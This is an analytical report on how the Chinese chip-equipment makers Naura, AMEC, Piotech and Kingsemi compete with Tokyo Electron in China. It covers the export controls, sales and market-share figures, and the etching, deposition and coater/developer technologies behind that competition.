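# Chinese Chip Equipment Makers and Tokyo Electron: Naura, AMEC, Piotech and Kingsemi

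## Tokyo Electron in China and the export controls

Tokyo Electron (TEL) is a Japanese company, founded in 1963, that makes machines for producing semiconductor chips. Its customers include Samsung Electronics and TSMC. Overseas buyers account for 90.2% of its sales, according to *Tokyo Electron Limited*, a profile by the investment research firm Envalith. In the spring of 2024, about half of its revenue came from China.

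Several Chinese companies now sell competing machines to the same chip factories (fabs). Naura Technology Group and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) make etching and deposition machines, Piotech makes deposition machines, and Kingsemi makes coater/developers, a product for which TEL holds nearly the whole world market. These firms have grown while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. State money and a purchasing rule have also helped them. Whether the controls strengthened these firms or held them back is in dispute. TEL's sales are a sensible place to begin, because companies like TEL lose revenue when a fab buys a Chinese machine instead of a Japanese one.

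### Etching, deposition and coater/developers

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and repeats much the same cycle of steps for each layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles.

The cycle typically starts with deposition, which adds a thin film of material. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react and leave a solid film on the wafer. Physical vapour deposition (PVD) knocks atoms off a solid target, usually a metal, and they settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) feeds in gases one after another, so the film grows about one layer of atoms at a time. ALD is slow, but it coats the inside of deep, narrow holes evenly.

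Next the wafer goes into the coater/developer, also called a track. It spins the wafer to spread a light-sensitive liquid called resist across it, then bakes the resist until it is firm. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. The wafer then returns to the track, where a second liquid dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, and the remaining resist forms a stencil. Fabs commonly connect the track directly to the lithography machine, so a fault in the track can idle the most expensive tool in the fab.

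Next, etching removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Dry etching does this with plasma, an electrically charged gas whose particles attack the exposed material. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer.

TEL sells all three kinds of machine, along with cleaning systems, equipment for advanced packaging, and wafer probers, which test chips before the wafer is cut up. Envalith reported that TEL, at a briefing on 30 April 2026, put its 2025 world share at 91% in coater/developers and 23% in dry etching.

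The etching figure is an average across very different jobs. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026), prepared at TEL's request, gives TEL a "commanding share" in etching the wiring that connects a chip's transistors, but a zero share in cutting the channel holes of 3D NAND, a type of memory that stacks its cells in tall columns. TEL hopes to enter that business with a cryogenic etching machine, which keeps the wafer very cold while the plasma cuts. TEL's head of investor relations said that the machine etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional systems and that sales would begin in 2026. The American legislation also mentions cryogenic etching.

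### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The United States first restricted exports to particular Chinese companies and later restricted whole classes of machine. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence. The listing stopped few chip tools, since Huawei designed chips and paid others to make them. In May 2020 the department therefore widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Foreign fabs that used American equipment now needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. In December 2020 the department listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and set a presumption that it would deny licences for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below. These figures refer to generations of chip technology, called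 nodes. Smaller numbers mean more advanced nodes, and the industry calls 28 nm and above mature.

The October 2022 rules went much further, requiring American toolmakers to get a licence to supply any fab in China that made logic chips at roughly 14 or 16 nm and below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. They also barred US citizens and residents from supporting production at such fabs without a licence, so American service engineers had to leave. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added more equipment to the control list and extended the licence requirements to other countries under US arms embargoes.

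None of this restricted a Japanese company selling Japanese machines in the way it restricted its American competitors. Japan closed part of that gap on 23 July 2023, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Eleven are deposition machines and three are etching machines. The list restricts very few coater/developers that a Chinese fab could use. It covers only those that handle resist for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, and no fab in China has an EUV machine from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them.

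The Japanese ordinance also differs from the American rules. It controls listed machines and the technology for them, and does not name China. Exporters need individual licences for most destinations outside a group of 42 favoured countries and regions. The ordinance left TEL free to sell unlisted machines for mature chips. It had nothing like the American ban on supporting advanced fabs, so Japanese engineers could keep servicing machines that Chinese customers already owned.

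On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 24 more types of equipment to its controls and 140 organisations to the Entity List. These included, for the first time, a large group of Chinese toolmakers, such as Naura, Piotech, SiCarrier and the Shanghai arm of ACM Research, which makes cleaning machines. AMEC was not added. The department had already listed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, in December 2022. Controls on sales to fabs give them a reason to try Chinese machines, but listing a toolmaker makes it harder for the company to buy the foreign parts that go into its machines.

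The December 2024 package also included a new Foreign Direct Product Rule for equipment, which could have covered machines made in Japan. The department exempted Japan and the Netherlands because both had controls of their own. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would change that arrangement by giving allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line with the American ones, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. An earlier version would have banned cryogenic etching tools for all of China, including fabs that make mature chips. Lawmakers dropped that provision, which would have closed China to a product TEL was only just bringing to market. Unless Congress enacts the bill, alone or as part of the annual defence bill, Japan's own list chiefly determines what TEL may ship.

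### Tokyo Electron's sales in China

China provided 50% of TEL's sales in April–June 2024, almost a year after Japan's licensing ordinance took effect, so licensing did not bring an early collapse in TEL's Chinese business. By January–March 2026 the share had fallen to 27%. Both figures come from a Nikkei Asia article, as retold in Chinese by 齐 (2026) in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*.

China's share of TEL's sales fell by nearly half in under two years, but TEL's sales in China fell by less than that because its sales elsewhere grew. Total sales rose from 555.0 billion yen in the earlier quarter, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2026), to 711.8 billion in the later one, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. The figures for two quarters in between come from Investing.com's *Tokyo Electron Q1 FY2026 slides* and *Tokyo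 Electron raises full-year guidance after strong Q2 results* (2025). Multiplying each total by the Chinese share gives approximate sales in China in yen.

| Quarter | Total sales (billion yen) | China's share | Sales in China (billion yen) | Sales elsewhere (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 555.0 | 50% | 278 | 278 |
| April–June 2025 | 549 | 38.6% | 212 | 337 |
| July–September 2025 | 630.0 | 40.3% | 254 | 376 |
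| January–March 2026 | 711.8 | 27% | 192 | 520 |

Between the first and last rows, sales in China fell by about 85 billion yen, or 31%. Sales elsewhere rose by about 242 billion. Had Chinese sales held steady at 278 billion while the rest grew as it did, China's share would still have dropped to about 35%. Growth elsewhere therefore explains some 15 of the 23 percentage points, and the fall in Chinese sales explains about 8. (Taking the two changes in the opposite order gives 14 and 9, which makes little difference.)

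A loss of 31% is still serious, but Chinese sales recovered by about a fifth between the spring and summer quarters of 2025 before dropping again. The decline also looks larger because it is measured from 2024, an unusual year. The Chinese share had already come down to 34.3% in January–March 2025. In the briefing transcribed as *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, TEL's managers attributed this to customers having pulled shipments forward and to a peak in investment by newer Chinese chipmakers. Neither reason involves a Chinese competitor. Managers have some motive to prefer such explanations, but a fab that buys early will buy less later, whoever the supplier is.

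Growth elsewhere did not immediately make up for the decline in China. In the financial year to March 2026, TEL's overseas sales fell by 1.7%, which Envalith attributes mainly to slower investment in China, while sales within Japan rose by 26%. In December 2025, the finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, still expected that equipment for advanced chips would reach nearly 40% of sales and offset the Chinese decline, according to a Nikkei interview cited in TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

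On 30 October 2026 TEL forecast that operating profit would rise 87% to 1.17 trillion yen for the year to March 2027, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). Kawamoto said there were "no signs" that customers' interest was slowing down. The AI boom is driving the demand, particularly from makers of advanced logic chips and DRAM, the working memory of computers. In April TEL had expected coater/developer revenue to grow by more than 50% over the year and etching revenue by more than 25%.

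TEL's profits are therefore a poor guide to how it is faring against Chinese rivals. It can lose ground in China, its largest market, and still post record results in the same year if fabs in Taiwan and South Korea are buying fast enough, as they were in 2025. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *半導体製造装置メーカー各社の 26/3 期決算の注目点* (2026), a review of Japanese toolmakers' results, reports that equipment sales that year rose 90% in Taiwan and 26% in South Korea but were roughly flat in China.

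### Five Japanese toolmakers and a flat market

TEL was not alone in selling less to China. It and four other Japanese companies, Advantest, Screen Holdings, Disco and Kokusai Electric, had combined Chinese sales of 1.47 trillion yen in the year to March 2026. Nikkei called the decline the first on record. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) gives the decline as 10% in its headline but 12% beside the yen total. The 12% figure is the better one to use because it accompanies an actual amount and Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, also gives it. TEL's Chinese sales in the three quarters of that year shown in the table were about 658 billion yen, or 45% of the five companies' total for the full year.

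The total combines falling sales of front-end machines, which form circuits on the wafer, with rising sales of back-end machines, which test and package the finished chips. The combined Chinese sales of the three front-end companies, TEL, Screen and Kokusai, fell by nearly 20%. Advantest, which makes test equipment, sold about 20% more in China, and Disco, which makes machines for cutting and grinding wafers, sold nearly 10% more.

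The front-end decline looks like displacement because the Chinese market was flat. China bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, about the same as the year before and 37% of the world total, according to figures from the industry association SEMI that 齐 cites. If Japanese suppliers sold less, others must have sold more. American and European suppliers are unlikely candidates because they were struggling too. China's share of ASML's sales fell by 8 percentage points in a year, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, though this share has the same ambiguity as TEL's. Nikkei is probably right that Chinese toolmakers filled the gap.

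However, this inference is less certain than it seems. SEMI's figure covers calendar 2025, while the Japanese financial year ends three months later and includes TEL's weak first quarter of 2026. The total for all equipment could also have stayed flat while the front-end market shrank and the back-end market grew.

The Japanese research firm MIR estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of back-end equipment in China, by value, rose from 19% in 2021 to 36% in 2025, while their share of front-end equipment rose less, from 10% to 21%. Yet the Japanese companies whose sales in China grew were the back-end ones. A foreign company's sales need not fall when Chinese suppliers gain share, if the market grows quickly enough. TEL had trouble because it sells mostly front-end machines, and its Chinese customers were no longer expanding as they had in 2024.

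TEL's president, Toshiki Kawai, responded to the Nikkei figures by saying that the company's advantages in safety, environmental performance and productivity had not changed. Jun Okamoto, a consultant at KPMG, expected foreign companies' share of the Chinese market to keep falling. Both could be right, because a fab making power chips or chips for cars may not need the best machine available. Nikkei reports that many of the Chinese chipmakers now expanding in those fields are equipping their new lines with Chinese tools.

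### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' market share vary considerably. MIR's figure for 2025 is 21% of front-end equipment by value. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, a report for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gives roughly 35% for the same year, up from about 25% in 2024. In a market of 49.3 billion dollars, those shares would be 10.4 billion and 17.3 billion dollars. The two estimates count different things, so the difference of about 7 billion dollars does not mean that either is wrong.

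Back-end equipment, which MIR's 21% leaves out, explains at most a small part of the gap. MIR puts the Chinese share of back-end equipment at 36%, so the overall share would reach 35% only if back-end machines made up more than nine tenths of the equipment China buys, and they are a small part of it. If they were a tenth, the overall share by value would be 22.5%.

More importantly, the other estimate measures spending, while the DIGITIMES figure, read literally, is a share of tools installed, in which a cleaning machine and a lithography machine count equally. One advanced lithography machine can cost more than a whole row of cleaning machines, and Chinese fabs still buy most of their lithography equipment abroad. If both estimates are accurate and describe roughly the same purchases, the average Chinese tool costs about half as much as the average foreign one. Some of that gap will come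 from lower prices for similar machines and some from Chinese firms selling more of the cheaper kinds, so a Chinese etching machine does not necessarily sell for half the price of TEL's.

The word "installed" is also ambiguous. It could refer to all the machines in Chinese fabs or only to those installed during 2025. The size of the change favours the second reading. For the Chinese share of all machines to rise from 25% to 35% in one year, fabs would have had to add about 15% to their stock and buy all the new machines from Chinese suppliers. They clearly did not, since TEL reported sales in China.

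Earlier estimates have the same problem. Estimates for 2023 include both 9.6% and 15%. The lower figure is below MIR's front-end share for 2021, so comparing the two would suggest that Chinese toolmakers lost share just as the October 2022 controls took effect. Trends can only be judged by using the same measure throughout. By MIR's measure, Chinese suppliers roughly doubled their share of front-end spending in four years, but foreign companies still took 79% of it in 2025.

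## Etching and deposition: Naura, AMEC and Piotech

Chinese toolmakers doubled their share of China's front-end spending between 2021 and 2025. In etching, their share of purchases rose from 10% to 37%, according to MIR figures in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). In cleaning, it rose only from 23% to 30%. Naura and AMEC make nearly all Chinese-made etching machines.

### The three companies

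Naura, a state-backed company founded in 2001, is the largest Chinese toolmaker and has the broadest product range. It ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to figures from the Japanese research firm Global Net in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Only ASML, TEL and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research ranked higher. Bernstein, an investment research firm, lists etching, PVD, CVD, furnace and cleaning tools among Naura's products. Naura therefore competes with TEL across most of a front-end fab. In May 2026 it took control of Kingsemi.

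Engineers who had worked at Lam and Applied Materials founded AMEC in 2004. Etching machines brought in 9.8 billion of its 12.4 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, according to its annual report (中微公司, *2025 年年度报告*, 2026). AMEC makes both main kinds of plasma etcher. A capacitively coupled machine drives ions into the wafer with high energy, which suits hard insulating materials and deep holes. An inductively coupled machine spreads lower-energy ions very evenly, which suits softer or thinner films. By the end of 2025, AMEC had installed more than 5,000 capacitively coupled chambers and 1,800 inductively coupled ones. TEL's etching business is mainly in capacitively coupled machines, so AMEC is its closest Chinese rival in etching. Naura is stronger in inductively coupled machines.

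Piotech, based in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, concentrates on deposition. Its main product is a machine for plasma-enhanced CVD, in which a plasma helps the gases react at lower temperatures. TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026) reports that these machines rank first in China by installed base.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes Naura, AMEC and Piotech as state-backed. The Big Fund, a Chinese state fund that buys stakes in chip companies, has invested in Naura and AMEC.

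### Shares of the world market

In July 2025 CSET published *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which compares toolmakers' market shares in 2019 and 2024. The shares are based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights, which supplements those reports with public information and modelling. The shares are worldwide, and the data do not record where a company sold its machines. CSET warns against using market share to judge what particular machines can do, because it lags behind innovation.

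| Type of machine | Chinese share of the world market, 2024 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 | Naura, AMEC |
| PVD | 10% | +9 | Naura |
| CVD | 7% | +6 | Piotech, Naura |
| ALD | under 1% | no gain | none of any size |

The dry etching market was worth about $18.5 billion in 2024. American companies had 59% of it and Japanese companies 29%. Naura and AMEC had around 5% each. They have gained nearly all of that since 2019, while every other country lost share.

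China's share of all deposition machines rose from 2% to 7%, while Japan's fell by about 5.5 points to 15% and the American share barely moved from 61%. Not all of Japan's loss was TEL's, because Japan lost 4 points in PVD, where its main supplier is Ulvac. In CVD, American companies held 78% and China came second with 7%, so Japan had less than 7%. Piotech's gains in CVD, nearly all of them in 2023 and 2024, threaten Applied Materials and Lam more than they threaten TEL.

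TEL's deposition business leans towards furnaces, which treat a whole batch of wafers in a heated tube. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the Japanese company Kokusai holds about 70% of the market for batch ALD and TEL most of the rest. China's share in tube furnaces rose by 8 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, and Naura now wins orders that would once have gone to TEL or Kokusai. According to TrendForce (2026), Naura's furnaces account for more than 60% of the equipment on SMIC's 28 nm lines, which presumably means more than 60% of the furnaces.

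By 2025 Chinese companies had 10.2% of the world market for etching and cleaning machines and 9.8% of the market for deposition machines, according to CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). The deposition share rose by 2.4 points in 2025, about half its total gain over the previous five years. Share was also harder to gain that year. Between 2019 and 2024 China's equipment purchases grew much faster than the world's, so a company that sold only in China could gain world share without winning a larger part of Chinese orders. In 2025 Chinese spending was flat while world sales of front-end equipment rose by 11%, according to a company filing printed in China Securities Journal (2026). If the deposition market grew at that rate too, Chinese companies' deposition revenue rose by nearly half. Since their home market was not growing, they must have taken most of the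 increase from foreign suppliers.

### Shares within China

TrendForce, relaying Chinese press reports in January 2026, put the domestic share in etching and thin-film deposition at over 40%. CSET's figures provide a rough check. China bought about 36.5% of the world's equipment in 2025. If Chinese companies sold all their deposition machines at home, and deposition takes up the same share of equipment spending in China as elsewhere, their 9.8% share of the world deposition market would be about 27% of the Chinese one. The same calculation for etching and cleaning gives 28%.

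These estimates could be off in either direction. Any sales abroad would lower them. If Chinese fabs spend a smaller share of their budgets on these tools than foreign fabs do, the true figures are higher. This may be why MIR's estimates for etching (37%) and cleaning (30%) both exceed 28%. Still, no estimate based on spending reaches 40%.

The 40% figure probably counts machines rather than their value, like the 35% for all equipment in the same press reports. By value, the overall share was only 23%, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). Two in five etching and deposition machines could well be Chinese while foreign companies still earn most of the revenue.

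### Etching deep holes in memory chips

A fab can buy a Chinese etcher for the easy steps and keep a foreign one for the hard steps, so even an accurate market share figure is a poor measure of technical level. Etching the channel holes of 3D NAND is one of the hardest steps. The fab first deposits a tall stack of alternating silicon oxide and silicon nitride films, then etches narrow holes through the whole stack. Current chips have more than 200 layers of memory cells. According to AMEC's annual report, the holes are 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide, or more. At 60:1, a hole 100 nm wide is 6 micrometres deep.

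The plasma is above the wafer, so ions and gas have to pass through the mouth of the hole. Ions that enter at a slight angle hit the wall and make the hole bulge or bend. Fresh gas has to flow down while waste gas flows up, and etching slows as the hole deepens. More energetic ions reach the bottom more reliably, but they wear away the mask that protects the rest of the surface. If the hole narrows towards the bottom, the memory cells there behave differently from those at the top.

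AMEC has made more progress on this problem than its 5% share of the world market would suggest. The company says its Primo UD-RIE machine went into mass production for very deep holes in 2024 and for very deep trenches in 2025. A separate inductively coupled cryogenic etcher has passed a customer's tests and won repeat orders for that customer's next generation of chips. TrendForce reported that AMEC launched the Primo XD-RIE, for aspect ratios of 70:1 to 90:1, in September 2026. The launch is weaker evidence of progress than the repeat orders, because a fab has to test a new etcher on its own wafers before relying on it.

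Naura also sells to memory makers. Reuters reported at the end of 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Naura supplied etchers for chips with more than 300 layers. China Daily (2026) quotes a commentator who called Naura a key supplier of etching equipment for a Chinese company's advanced memory chips.

Outside China, Lam Research dominates channel-hole etching, so AMEC's success with deep holes takes potential sales from Lam. It also hurts TEL indirectly, because Chinese memory makers may no longer need the cryogenic machine TEL hopes to enter that business with. Yet Lam's sales in China grew by 36% in 2025, according to Bernstein's *中国半导体设备*, while growth slowed for most other foreign toolmakers. Chinese etchers can gain share quickly and still leave room for Lam, at least while memory makers are expanding.

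### Logic chips and the 3 nm claim

AMEC has developed a new capacitively coupled machine for etching a chip's wiring, an area where TEL is strong. It is designed to cut contact holes and the trenches for metal wiring at 7 nm and below. At the time of its annual report, AMEC had built a prototype in the laboratory and planned process tests for the first quarter of 2026. Reuters reported that Naura had etchers in use for 14 nm production and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. For advanced logic in China, the evidence points to both companies' etchers being in production at 14 nm and in trials below that.

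AMEC makes bolder claims about foreign fabs. Its annual report states that it has sold capacitively coupled etchers in volume to overseas 3 nm lines and to lines for the generation after that. Press accounts are more modest. China Daily wrote that 5 nm production lines reportedly use AMEC's etchers. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, wrote in January 2026 that a 5 nm etcher had entered validation at TSMC, a step that comes before use in production.

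These accounts could all be true of different machines. A 3 nm line etches each wafer many times, and only some of those steps cut the smallest features. A sale to such a line is therefore good evidence that AMEC's machines are reliable enough for a demanding customer, but weak evidence that they can replace TEL's or Lam's on the critical steps. AMEC's advertised precision of 0.02 nm per minute describes how closely the etching speeds of two chambers match, not the width of the features the machine can cut.

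### The gap in atomic layer deposition

In deposition, Chinese companies are furthest behind in ALD, which again matters partly because of deep holes. Fabs fill a chip's contact holes with tungsten after lining them with a thin barrier, usually titanium nitride. They used to deposit the barrier by PVD, but as the holes became narrower and deeper, too little material reached the lower walls. Fabs increasingly switched to ALD, which coats the whole hole evenly. Chinese companies have a larger share of the PVD market than of the CVD or ALD markets, but PVD no longer coats these holes well enough in advanced chips.

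AMEC is trying to close the gap. It reports repeat volume-production orders from memory and logic customers for its tungsten machines, which include an ALD model. Its ALD machines for the metal gates of advanced transistors are still on trial with several logic customers. In September 2026 it launched an ALD machine that deposits molybdenum for the wiring inside tall memory stacks. Given the repeat orders, the Chinese share of ALD has probably risen since 2024, when it was below 1%.

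AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said in May 2025 that the company would soon finish developing more than 20 types of thin-film machine that foreign governments restrict for export to China, according to China Daily. Customers still have to test new machines after development, which can be expensive for the supplier. Piotech's sales grew quickly in the first half of 2025, but its net profit fell by 27% because of the high cost of new products that customers were still testing.

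### Revenue, margins and price wars

Chinese toolmakers' revenue grew by an average of 30.5% in 2025, against 9.3% for the leading foreign companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). AMEC's revenue rose by 36.6%. Piotech's nearly doubled in the first nine months, to 4.2 billion yuan. Naura took in 27.1 billion yuan over the same period, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

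Naura's revenue grew more slowly in the first half of 2026, rising 24.9% to 20.1 billion yuan, according to Zhitong Finance's *North China Chuang (002371.SZ) announced semi-annual results* (2026). At June 2026 exchange rates, that is about 240 billion yen a quarter, compared with TEL's sales in China of about 192 billion yen in January–March. Naura sells nearly everything in China, so it has probably overtaken TEL there, although some of its revenue comes from electronic components and machines for other industries.

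Profits have not kept up with revenue. Naura's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its machines, fell by 2.8 points to 41.4% in the first nine months of 2025, and AMEC's fell by 1.9 points to 39.2% over the full year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. In the first half of 2026, nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that gross margins mostly did not rise. Naura's net profit rose by only 5%.

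AMEC seems to be an exception, since its net profit quadrupled in that half-year to about 2.8 billion yuan. But 中微公司's *2026 年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026) discloses that about 2.0 billion yuan of gains came from its stakes in other companies. Without one-off items, profit still roughly doubled to 1.1 billion yuan, according to a report of the final results on the investment platform Webull. Gross profit grew by 0.68 billion yuan on 1.73 billion of extra revenue, a margin of 39% on the new sales, so the decline in AMEC's gross margin had at least paused.

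Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames the falling margins on Chinese suppliers undercutting one another at fabs that used to buy foreign machines. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of the China Electronic Production Equipment Industry Association, said that many types of equipment have more than 10 or even 20 Chinese developers that make similar products and often fight price wars, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026).

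This explanation fits etching less well than the industry as a whole. AMEC and Naura held stable shares of 47% and 48% of Chinese companies' dry-etching sales in 2025, by Bernstein's estimate. Any price war in etching is therefore mainly between those two, and small newcomers have won little from either. In deposition, Naura alone had 65%. Wang also said that front-end equipment has fewer overlapping products than back-end equipment because it takes more money and longer research to develop. The cost of introducing new machines, which hurt Piotech, may explain as much of the squeeze as the number of competitors.

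The companies are nevertheless planning for far larger sales. AMEC expects its factories to be able to produce more than 70 billion yuan of equipment a year within about five years, over five times its 2025 revenue, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Piotech sought to raise up to 4.6 billion yuan from investors for a production base, a research centre and working capital. The Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned the plan because Piotech had not yet spent all the money it had already raised for the same base, according to 天健's *关于拓荆科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票审核问询函中有关财务事项的说明* (2025), an accounting firm's letter to the exchange. If demand falls short of these plans, price competition will probably get worse.

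Demand is strong for now. CXMT and YMTC, China's leading makers of DRAM and NAND, are both expanding, and Yole Group, a market research firm, expects equipment makers to benefit most. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports record orders for etching and deposition machines but warns that late component deliveries could delay the resulting revenue.

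## Coater/developers: Kingsemi against Tokyo Electron's strongest product

Chinese companies hold about a tenth of the world market in etching and in deposition. In coater/developers, TEL had 91% in 2025, leaving 9% for all other suppliers. Kingsemi, the main Chinese supplier, has been in business for more than twenty years.

### A wafer's path through the machine

A coater/developer is a cabinet of small stations stacked in layers, with robots that carry wafers between them. The wafer usually first receives an anti-reflective coating, which keeps light from bouncing back off the layers below. At a spin station, a nozzle then releases resist onto the centre of the wafer, and spinning throws most of it off the edge. A hot plate drives out the solvent, and a cold plate brings the wafer to the temperature at which the scanner works. (A scanner is a lithography machine that exposes the wafer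 strip by strip.)

Small errors in temperature matter because silicon expands as it warms. An extra hundredth of a degree moves the edge of a 300 mm wafer outwards by about 4 nm, while ASML's newer immersion scanners align one layer with another to within 1.3 nm. The scanner can measure and correct uniform expansion, but uneven expansion is much harder to correct.

A robot passes the wafer to the scanner and takes it back after exposure. In most modern resists, the light releases a little acid, and a second bake lets the acid spread and change how easily the resist dissolves. Too much heat spreads the acid too far and changes the width of the lines. The delay before this bake has to be the same for every wafer, because the acid keeps moving and traces of chemicals in the air neutralise it. Another spin station then develops the pattern and rinses the wafer with water. A final bake often hardens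 the remaining resist.

The track has to do all this at the scanner's pace. According to Kingsemi's annual report for 2025, ASML's current mainstream KrF scanner exposes about 240 to 260 wafers an hour, a newer model exposes 330 and the next will expose 400. At 300 an hour, a finished wafer has to leave the track every 12 seconds. A single spin step takes much longer than that, so the machine needs many stations working in parallel. With 36 spin stations, it has 432 seconds of station time for each wafer, or 144 seconds for each of three spin steps. Robots supply the stations, and one wafer can travel more than 100 metres inside the machine.

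To evaluate a new track, a fab has to connect it to one of its own scanners and run its own resists and processes, which takes scanner time away from production. Kingsemi describes this testing as long and costly, and says that customers rarely leave a supplier once its machine has passed. This reluctance to switch protects TEL for now, but it would also protect Kingsemi at any fab that approved its machines.

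### Tokyo Electron's share, in the world and in China

TEL had 92% of the world coater/developer market in 2024 and 100% of the market for tracks used with EUV scanners, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报. The EUV monopoly has no direct effect on Chinese fabs, which have no EUV scanners, but it gives TEL work at the most demanding fabs in the world. SemiMedia's *TEL Unveils Advanced R&D Facility in Kumamoto to Target 1nm Tool Development* (2025) reports that TEL also develops coating and patterning methods with ASML and the Belgian research centre Imec. TEL plans to spend more than 1.5 trillion yen on research over five years, a yearly rate about 50 times Kingsemi's in 2025, though TEL spreads the money over many more products.

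Kingsemi calls the domestic share of China's coater/developer market low and gives no figure, but TEL's world share sets a rough ceiling. If China buys 37% of the world's coater/developers, as it does of all equipment, and Chinese companies made every machine that TEL did not, they would have 24% of the Chinese market. China may buy a smaller share, since it has no use for EUV tracks. If it bought 30%, the ceiling would rise to 30%. The true share must be lower than either figure, because Screen of Japan and Semes of South Korea also sell coater/developers.

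Kingsemi's revenue suggests a much lower figure. The company puts the Chinese market for front-end coater/developers and physical cleaning machines, which remove particles with brushes and sprays, at roughly 10 billion yuan. Its mainland sales of all products were 1.78 billion yuan in 2025. If half of that came from front-end coater/developers, Kingsemi would have about 9% of the combined market, and somewhat more of the market for coater/developers alone. The half is an assumption, but a domestic share of around a tenth seems likely. MIR estimates the domestic share in etching at 37%.

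### Kingsemi's machines and orders

Kingsemi grew out of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in 2002. It has carried out several projects under a state research programme for chipmaking equipment, according to its *Company Introduction*. It listed in Shanghai in 2019 and launched its FT(III)300 on 17 December 2022. TechNode reported that the machine had 36 spin stations, handled 300 wafers an hour and could take 12 more stations.

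With 48 spin stations, the machine would have as much spin time per wafer at 400 wafers an hour as it has with 36 stations at 300. The robots and hot plates would also have to keep up. Kingsemi is developing a new layout with faster wafer transfer, which suggests that adding stations to the old one is not enough. In August 2025 it was still looking for a customer to test this design, called FTEX, according to *芯源微(688037.SH)* (葛, 2025). In its annual report the following April, Kingsemi said that work on its next-generation machine was going well and that it would seek process tests as soon as possible.

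Lithography classes take their names from the light source. I-line light comes from a mercury lamp, while KrF and ArF are lasers named after the gases in them. Immersion lithography puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The nodes below come from LeadLeo (2026), a Chinese market research firm.

| Lithography | Wavelength | Typical nodes | Kingsemi's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
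| i-line | 365 nm | 250–800 nm | In volume production at several customers |
| KrF | 248 nm | 130–180 nm | In volume production at several customers |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 65–130 nm | Announced as compatible in 2022; not in the 2025 product list |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm, equivalent to 134 nm in water | 7–45 nm | On sale; no production results given for this class |

Kingsemi also has "offline" machines in production, which apply coatings without a connection to a scanner. These are easier to sell to a fab because a fault in one does not stop the scanner.

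The immersion entry is the hardest to judge. Kingsemi reports that its high-end tracks run in volume production alongside the world's mainstream scanners, but it names only offline, i-line and KrF machines when it describes good results at customers' fabs. 葛 wrote that its products covered nodes of 28 nm and above by 2024. That coverage may not include immersion, because a 28 nm fab uses immersion for its finest layers and KrF and i-line for the coarser ones. The missing dry ArF machine may matter less, since a track good enough for immersion should handle most dry ArF work.

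Kingsemi's sales have grown slowly for a company with such a small share of its home market. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Quartr's *KINGSEMI (688037) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) | Net profit without one-off items (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,717 | 251 | 187 |
| 2024 | 1,754 | 203 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1,948 | 72 | −18 |
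| January–June 2026 | 897 | 8 | −45 |

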